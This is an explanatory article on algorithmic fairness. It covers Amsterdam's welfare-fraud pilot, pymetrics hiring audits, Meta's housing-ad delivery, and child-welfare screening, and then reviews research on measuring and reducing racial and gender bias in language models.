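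The pilot used nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists April to July. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to the investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

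### Why did the bias turn round?

The conflict between fairness definitions explains why the second row of the table points in the opposite direction and why flags became less equally reliable after reweighting. It does not explain the reversal, because in the pilot the model failed on the measure the city had chosen.

The theorems show that certain gaps cannot all be zero, but all of them can still shrink. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result when it claims that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another if the groups differ in how often they deserve investigation. If the city had ignored a randomly chosen 15% of the flags against foreigners, the gaps in the table would have fallen from 18 points to 10 for flag rates, from 4 to 1 for false positive shares, and from 18 to 11 for false positive rates. The reliability of flags would have stayed the same. If a better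 model had also found a quarter more of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation, without extra mistakes, the gap in reliability would have fallen from 6 points to 1 and the gap in flag rates to 5.

Biased labels are another possible cause. Both the labels and the count of mistakes depend on investigators' opinions. If investigators were quicker to clear women, the model would appear to wrongly flag women more often. But the first test relied on the same kind of judgement and found more mistakes about men. So biased judgement could explain the reversal only if the investigators' standards had changed, perhaps because their decisions in the pilot had real consequences.

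The training data were also unrepresentative. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas the caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The training cases were also people whom someone had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers sent women to the investigators on weaker grounds, more of those women would turn out to have done nothing wrong, and the model would learn to treat features common among women as signs of lower risk. This would fit the first model making more mistakes about men and foreigners, but it doesn't explain why later mistakes were more often about women and Dutch nationals.

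Reweighting could have overcorrected for nationality if the applicants of 2023 differed from those of 2021 and 2022. But this does not easily explain the result for women. On the old applications, reweighting had left men as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, yet in the pilot the gap between men and women also reversed. Something else must have changed, or the gap in the pilot was partly due to chance.

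The model flagged so many people because its threshold was too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation will give scores that are far too high if the real share is 7%. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds it harder to explain why the model wrongly flagged different groups than before. A low threshold makes mistakes more common but doesn't determine which group they affect.

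Chance deserves more attention in accounts of the pilot. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women (the counts are invented). That is also a difference of about 22%. If the model treated men and women alike, a difference at least this large would still appear about 15% of the time. The gap by nationality could be similarly uncertain. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, so its records are not entirely reliable.

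None of these explanations can be ruled out, and several could be true together. The system treated groups almost equally on a year of stored applications, but not on a few months of new ones. De Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped determine whether the difference was due to chance. The alderman responsible decided he could not justify a system that might be heavily biased.

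After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly pick out women and Dutch nationals more often. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. It is also unclear how the caseworkers compare with the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' reading during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications. If the model did replace them, nobody knows whether caseworkers would have treated the 2023 applicants more equally. The register entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process, a conclusion based on tests done before the pilot.

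### A vendor that tested every model

pymetrics replaced the first reading of job applications with computer games. In one of them, applicants pump up balloons, which is meant to show how they deal with risk. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to tell them apart from a random sample of other players. The model then recommended applicants who played like the staff. It did not use applicants' names, race or sex.

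The company knew that this could still produce disparities, so before releasing each model, it tested the model on past players who had stated their race and sex. If the model failed the four-fifths rule for any group, pymetrics had to retrain it or abandon it.

In 2020 the company paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit this procedure. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues found that the code did what the company said. They tried to get a biased model through the procedure using manipulated data about an employer's staff, and failed. The university received the money in advance, as a grant that did not depend on the result. The peer-reviewed version, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. The audit did not examine whether the games predict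 performance at work, or how the company rechecked models after releasing them.

A second audit looked at actual applicants. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) combined the results of all the models pymetrics used in 2022 for employers with a presence in the city. The models recommended 50.7% of black applicants and 55.4% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.915, and passed the audit. The auditors wrote that they did not certify the model as "bias-free", but the *Summary of Bias Audit Results* from Harver, which now owns pymetrics, presents a pass from the same auditors as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased".

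### What the average concealed

pymetrics also gave independent researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022, without the right to veto what they published. They cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, first repeated the kind of analysis that the company had passed. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from black people and 58.3% of those from white people. The ratio is 0.90, well above four-fifths.

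They then tested each position separately, as American guidelines for employers require. A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule for that group and the difference was statistically significant. Because testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

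| Applicants | Positions tested | With adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The second percentage for black applicants is a share of applications, not of people, and it is much larger than the first because these positions attracted more applications than average. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* says that 26% of black applicants applied to such positions, but according to the paper 31% did so at least once.

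A small example shows how pooling hides the disparity. Suppose 100 white and 100 black people apply for each of four jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs 1 to 3, each | 58 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Job 4 | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 |
| All four together | 234 of 400 | 210 of 400 | 0.90 |

The three equal jobs dilute the large gap in the fourth. Stanford HAI gives a different example, in which a tool favours black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two gaps cancel out. Dilution was probably more important here, since hardly any positions had adverse impact against white applicants. In the 82 positions that disfavoured black applicants, the models would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications if they had matched the rate for the group recommended most often. This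 is 7.5% of all applications from black people, more than the gap of 5.8 percentage points between black and white applicants in the pooled figures.

The New York audit therefore measured an average across everything the vendor offers, which matters little to someone applying for a particular job. The city's guidance appears to call for merging the data in this way. But testing each position separately can miss disparities in positions with few applicants. If 400 white and 40 black people apply for a job and the model recommends 60% and 45% of them, the ratio is 0.75, but the difference is not statistically significant. An auditor therefore needs both the results by position and the pooled figure.

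### Why models that passed could fail later

The test before release used past players, who had applied for all kinds of jobs, and applicants for one particular job may play differently. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white and 41% of black past players. The ratio is 0.82, so the model passes. If it then recommends 50% of white and 39% of black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.78. A rule that requires only a ratio above 0.8 leaves no margin for such a change. pymetrics (2023) acknowledged that the applicant pool can strongly affect the results, and said it checked its models frequently after release. The study does not show whether those checks missed the disparities or whether the company found them and left the models in use.

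Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, she says that taking risks with balloons may look different to someone living at the poverty line. She adds that the models learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse. Both ideas are plausible, but as she says, the study has no causal evidence.

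The disparities might have been larger if each model had not been tested, but the researchers could not measure this without untested models for the same jobs or human decisions about the same applicants. The nearest comparison they mention is an experiment that sent fictitious applications to large American employers and found discrimination against distinctively black names in 7% of positions. That experiment compared otherwise similar applicants, whereas the pymetrics figures compare everyone who applied, so the two percentages do not show whether people or models are fairer.

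The evidence has other limits. The data end in 2022, and the models may have changed since. Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers expect that the true number of affected applications is higher, because they counted only applicants who had stated their race and left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. But people who state their race may also differ from those who don't, which could skew the rates in either direction. Many applicants lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force. The records also don't show whom the employers hired, or whether the people the models rejected would have done the job well.

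The study also found that the models tended to reject the same people, a problem that comparing groups would not reveal. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If decisions about the same person were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all of them, but 10% were. The games are the same for most jobs and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so someone whose style of play suited few models could be rejected repeatedly. In the researchers' simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to be almost certain of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This could happen to people of any race, even if every model satisfied statistical parity.

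### Housing advertisements on Facebook

At Meta, which owns Facebook, a mitigation method did reduce a disparity once it was in use. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. The US government accused Meta of letting this software steer housing advertisements by race and sex. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which it introduced in January 2023.

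Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, the system compares them with everyone who was eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 40% of the views so far, the system changes the bids for showing the advertisement to later viewers. The *variance* in this example is 10%, because ten of every 100 views would have to go to women instead of men for the two shares to match. The settlement's requirements applied to most housing advertisements. Of these, 91.7% had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by race. This target is a form of statistical parity. Meta does not ask users for their race, so the system relies on estimates.

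Basileal Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system from outside by buying real advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the variance fell. The change can be credited to the mitigation because the system acts directly on who sees an advertisement and keeps correcting itself as results come in. Amsterdam's developers, by contrast, had fixed their weights before the pilot began.

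However, the improvement made it more expensive to reach each person, so the same budget reached fewer people, which is partly levelling down. Imana and colleagues tried another way of evening out the audience that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss was avoidable. The settlement measured balance by views rather than by people reached. If 100 women see an advertisement once each and ten men see it ten times each, the views are balanced, but ten times as many women as men have seen the advertisement. View counts also can't show whether anyone found a better home as a result.

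### Child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, workers answer calls from people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected. Since 2016 a model has used the county's records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the child will later have to be removed from home. The workers see the score but usually decide for themselves whether to open an investigation.

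Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of these decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the scores alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the model's limitations.

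Here human judgement reduced the disparity that the model alone would have produced. But the comparison is with a hypothetical county that always follows the model, not with the county before it had the model, so it does not show that introducing the model made decisions more equal. A smaller gap in investigations is also not necessarily better for black children. An investigation can be a frightening intrusion or save a child's life, and the right number of investigations depends on how many children are in danger.

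Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills came closer to measuring that in a Colorado trial, where child-protection workers saw a similar model's risk score for only a randomly chosen subset of reports. When workers had the score, about 30% fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, and the racial gap in contact with child protection narrowed. Changes in the families or in county policy over time cannot explain the difference, because reports with and without visible scores came in during the same period.

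The trial compared having a score with having none, so its result cannot be attributed to a fairness constraint or to the model acting alone. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score freed them to concentrate on other details of the allegation. If so, testing the model's predictions on stored data could not have revealed the benefit in advance, much as tests in Amsterdam did not reveal the failure there. The trial took place in a single county and serious injuries are rare, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than 30%. Workers elsewhere may also respond to a score differently, as the judges in Kentucky did.

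## Do these methods work for language models?

The systems discussed so far each made one kind of decision, such as whether to inspect a benefit claim or recommend a job applicant. A *language model* writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text and then usually on people's ratings of its answers, a step called *training with human feedback*. The model can draft a letter, summarise a medical record or rank applicants, and its developers cannot list in advance everything people will use it for.

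The usual fairness definitions are hard to apply to a language model. To check equalized odds, an agency needs a decision, a true outcome and applicants whose groups are known. If a claimant asks a model to make a complaint letter more persuasive, there is no decision that could be a false positive, and several quite different letters could be equally good. Researchers have therefore mostly measured associations, such as whether a model writes more negative sentences about women than about men. Equal scores on that test would be a kind of statistical parity for tone, but women could still get less useful letters.

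### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose model cannot meet any of the main definitions of fairness. They begin with fairness through unawareness, which would require removing protected attributes from the training text. Their example is a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. If a developer replaces "Portugal" with "a country", readers can no longer infer that she went to Brazil. Deleting explicit mentions would also not be enough, because models can often guess a writer's age, gender and location from ordinary posts.

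Whether a model satisfies a group definition depends on the population. In the earlier example of the delivery company, a change in who applied broke equalized odds, and each use of a language model involves a different population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and co-authors that no non-trivial model can be fair for every population it might be applied to. Individual fairness would need a measure of how similar two people are for each purpose, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for each. Requirements can also conflict between uses. A lender may want a model that ignores sex, while a doctor needs one that takes pregnancy into account.

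Combining fair models does not guarantee a fair result. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen letters and another to screen résumés, and each satisfies statistical parity by passing 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If both pass the same 50 men but choose women independently of each other, 50 men and about 25 women pass both screens, so the combination violates statistical parity.

The word "impossibility" is stronger than the argument supports. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their claims mathematically or measure how far a model could partly satisfy the definitions. They also write that several group metrics cannot all hold at once in practice, even approximately, although Bell and colleagues found many approximate solutions. The argument does show that nobody can certify a model as fair for all purposes. But once an employer uses the model to accept or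 reject applicants, there is again a decision and a population to which the definitions apply.

Anthis and colleagues therefore propose that companies share data on how people use their models, and that researchers test specific uses together with the people concerned. Because there are too many uses to test by hand, they also suggest using other models for part of the testing.

### A test borrowed from the study of dialect

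Linguists have long studied prejudice with the *matched guise* technique, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They showed models a message in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its equivalent in standard American English, which begins "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers then compared how likely the model was to describe each speaker with a given adjective. One can express the difference as

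log [P(adjective | dialect text) / P(adjective | standard text)]

averaged over many texts. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the dialect text and 0.2% after the standard one, the value is about 0.69. Zero means that the dialect made no difference.

They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. These are some of the strongest associations, as listed in an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024):

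| | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933, about African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 2012, about African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, shown text in the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

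The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a message was the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the dialect texts and 62.1% of the standard ones. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the dialect texts and 22.8% of the standard ones. These results show that dialect alone can change the models' answers, but not how much it would matter alongside real evidence. Tests with Appalachian English and with error-filled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

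Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. When they asked about African Americans directly, the average favourability of the adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For the dialect texts, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that human feedback widened the gap between open and hidden stereotypes by concealing the racism. The gap grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1, but only because the open answers improved.

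All of these models are now several generations old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, repeated the test in 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, which all date from 2024. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gaps with *Cohen's d*, the average difference between the ratings of a tweet's two versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models rated each tweet separately, d for being articulate was between 0.59 and 0.69 in favour of standard English. When they rated both versions together, most gaps grew, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average d rose by about half. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. Larger gaps in direct comparisons matter for hiring, where an employer may ask a model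 to compare candidates.

Telling the models which dialect they were reading often widened the side-by-side gaps further. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which open stereotypes were more favourable than hidden ones. But Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans, not about a named dialect. Both results could be right if training has led models to describe African Americans favourably but not the dialect some of them speak.

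### A test borrowed from psychology

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, "flower" and "pleasant" share a key. People are usually faster when the pairing matches an association they already have. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, replaced speed with choice. They gave a model two group labels or names, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and told it to write one of them next to each word on a list. For a test about gender and school subjects, the score is

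(share of humanities paired with girls) + (share of sciences paired with boys) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means that every pair fits it. In one answer, GPT-4 paired five of seven humanities subjects with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (The paper describes this as associating science with boys 250% more often, but five is only 150% more than two.)

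Researchers tested eight models from 2024 or earlier and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Standard tests had not detected these biases. In one widely used test, for example, GPT-4 had correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions.

A second test asked for decisions about two people at once. Given a black and a white candidate and two jobs, GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive post and the black one for the secretarial post. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time, and that a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 wrote the word pairs and made the decision in the same prompt, so the pairs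 could have influenced the decision. The link might be weaker if the two tasks were in separate conversations.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, mostly from 2025. They wanted to know whether *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, would change the result. These are the average scores for 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study:

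| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large reductions, Claude's is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because it comes from the same model with reasoning switched on and off. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the change.

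Apsel and Jones expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general. To check, they used neutral words that usually appear alongside good or bad ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). Reasoning did not reduce these associations. A plausible explanation is that some models recognise a sensitive subject while reasoning and correct their answer. This would fit *Could you be wrong* (2025), in which ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own word pairs when prompted to reconsider. But a model that corrects an obvious stereotype in a word list may not correct a less obvious one in a hiring recommendation. Neither test seems to have been repeated on the leading models of late 2026.

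### When a model should distinguish between groups

In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis, apparently because of efforts to make its pictures more inclusive. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) see this as an example of a wider problem. Of the 37 existing fairness tests for language models that they reviewed, 32 rewarded a model for treating all groups alike, but the right answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, if a shop forbids employees to cover their heads, American law may require it to make an exception for a Muslim applicant's hijab but not for another applicant's baseball cap.

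Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, a model should distinguish between groups in half the questions and treat them alike in the other half. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half in which it picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* takes those correct answers as a share of themselves plus the cases in the second half where the model wrongly distinguished. An invented example shows how an instruction to be unbiased could affect the two measures:

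| | Right group picked, of 1,000 | Wrongly distinguished, of 1,000 | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 600 | 200 | 60% | 75% |
| After | 300 | 50 | 30% | 86% |

The model now makes three quarters fewer wrong distinctions, but it also misses half of the distinctions it used to make correctly. Counting only the wrong distinctions would make this look like a success.

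The researchers tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. On three of the larger models, instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer after these instructions that neither sex was.

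These experiments changed the models' instructions but not their training, so they don't show whether training a model to treat all groups alike would do the same damage, though it plausibly could. The questions also don't cover medicine, although Wang and colleagues cite evidence that medical models ignoring group differences can be worse at correcting racial disparities.

Half of the question sets have factual answers, while the answers to the rest depend on values. In one set, the correct answer is that employers should make a greater effort to recruit black management analysts than white ones. Someone who thinks fairness means ignoring race would disagree, and a model that gave their answer would lose points. This closely resembles the disagreement over whether to ignore a protected attribute or use it to equalise results. Wang and colleagues leave users to choose the sets whose values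 they accept. That works for an employer with one task, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to choose a default for people who disagree with one another.

### Instructions, further training and internal changes

The simplest mitigation method is to tell the model not to discriminate. When Kondapally and colleagues did this, bias fell in side-by-side comparisons, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. Instructions may also stop working in realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on screening résumés. Simple instructions against bias, which had seemed sufficient in earlier, artificial tests, failed once the prompt included details such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.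 Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

Developers can also train a model further. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give each dialect tweet the scores the model had originally given the standard version. They give conflicting accounts of which traits improved when the model rated tweets separately. In side-by-side ratings, d fell for four traits and rose for eight.

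A higher d does not necessarily mean a larger gap, because d is the average gap divided by the standard deviation. If the average gap is 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 0.4. Suppose training halves the average gap to 0.1 and makes most pairs nearly equal, so that the standard deviation falls to 0.2. Then d rises to 0.5, even though the model treats the dialects more alike. Reporting the average gaps before and after training would have been more informative.

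In the résumé study, researchers also tried changing the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers with which it represents the text it reads. They looked for a direction in these numbers along which résumés from different groups differed. They then moved every résumé to the same neutral point along that direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged. For instance, if résumés of black candidates averaged 3 along this direction and those of white candidates averaged 1, they would set every résumé to 2. In the open models where they could do this, the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1, and the models lost little general ability.

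This method applies fairness through unawareness inside the model, where it can also catch indirect cues such as the name of a college. It partly answers Anthis and colleagues, who thought that nobody could yet alter a model precisely enough to remove a bias in one task without harming others. An employer can switch the change on for résumés and off for questions about employment law, where the model needs to know about groups. But the method requires access to the model's activations, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

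Even a gap of 2.5 percentage points fails the four-fifths rule if an employer interviews 7.5% of one group and 5% of another. The study also used test prompts rather than following real applicants, so it can't show whom an employer would have hired.

### What do these tests measure?

GPT-4 favoured white candidates for the better job in the word-based hiring test, while several models favoured black candidates in the résumé study. Both results can be right because the models and tasks were different, but neither measures how biased language models are in general.

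Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating language models is a problem of social science measurement. They want researchers to distinguish the broad idea being measured, its precise definition, the instrument that measures it and the resulting numbers. Computer scientists tend to conflate these. To measure how often a model demeans people, for example, researchers would choose the groups and list specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, before writing instructions for the annotators who count these patterns. Someone with a disability could point out at the definition stage, without understanding software, that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

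Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, largely lack a precise definition of it, so the crowd workers who helped create them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues also warn against giving models tests designed for humans without checking what the results mean. This warning applies to the Implicit Association Test, which measures reaction times in people but word choices in models. Psychologists disagree about how well the original test predicts people's behaviour, and Bai and colleagues themselves advise against comparing human scores with those of models.

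A developer could object that this is too much work for a model with countless uses, especially since a test that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. Wallach and colleagues reply that better evaluation will take a lot of work with any method, and that high-stakes uses need the strongest evidence. Prioritizing those uses is reasonable, but it leaves many others untested.

Another objection is that some evaluations need no abstract concept. For example, an employer can count how many men and women its model selects. That seems to be enough to measure the disparity. But to find out whether the model selects people who would do the job well, the employer also has to define and measure good job performance.

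Using other models as judges, as Anthis and colleagues suggest, would make testing cheaper. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, think researchers have adopted such judges too quickly. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but the human raters often had vague instructions. Researchers who used the same collection of summaries in different studies gave their judges different definitions of "fluency", and one study included none.

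A judge may also have the prejudice it is meant to detect. Judges often compare two texts side by side, and Kondapally and colleagues found larger dialect gaps in that setting. Before relying on a judge, a developer could give it the same answers in African American English and standard English and check whether the scores differ.
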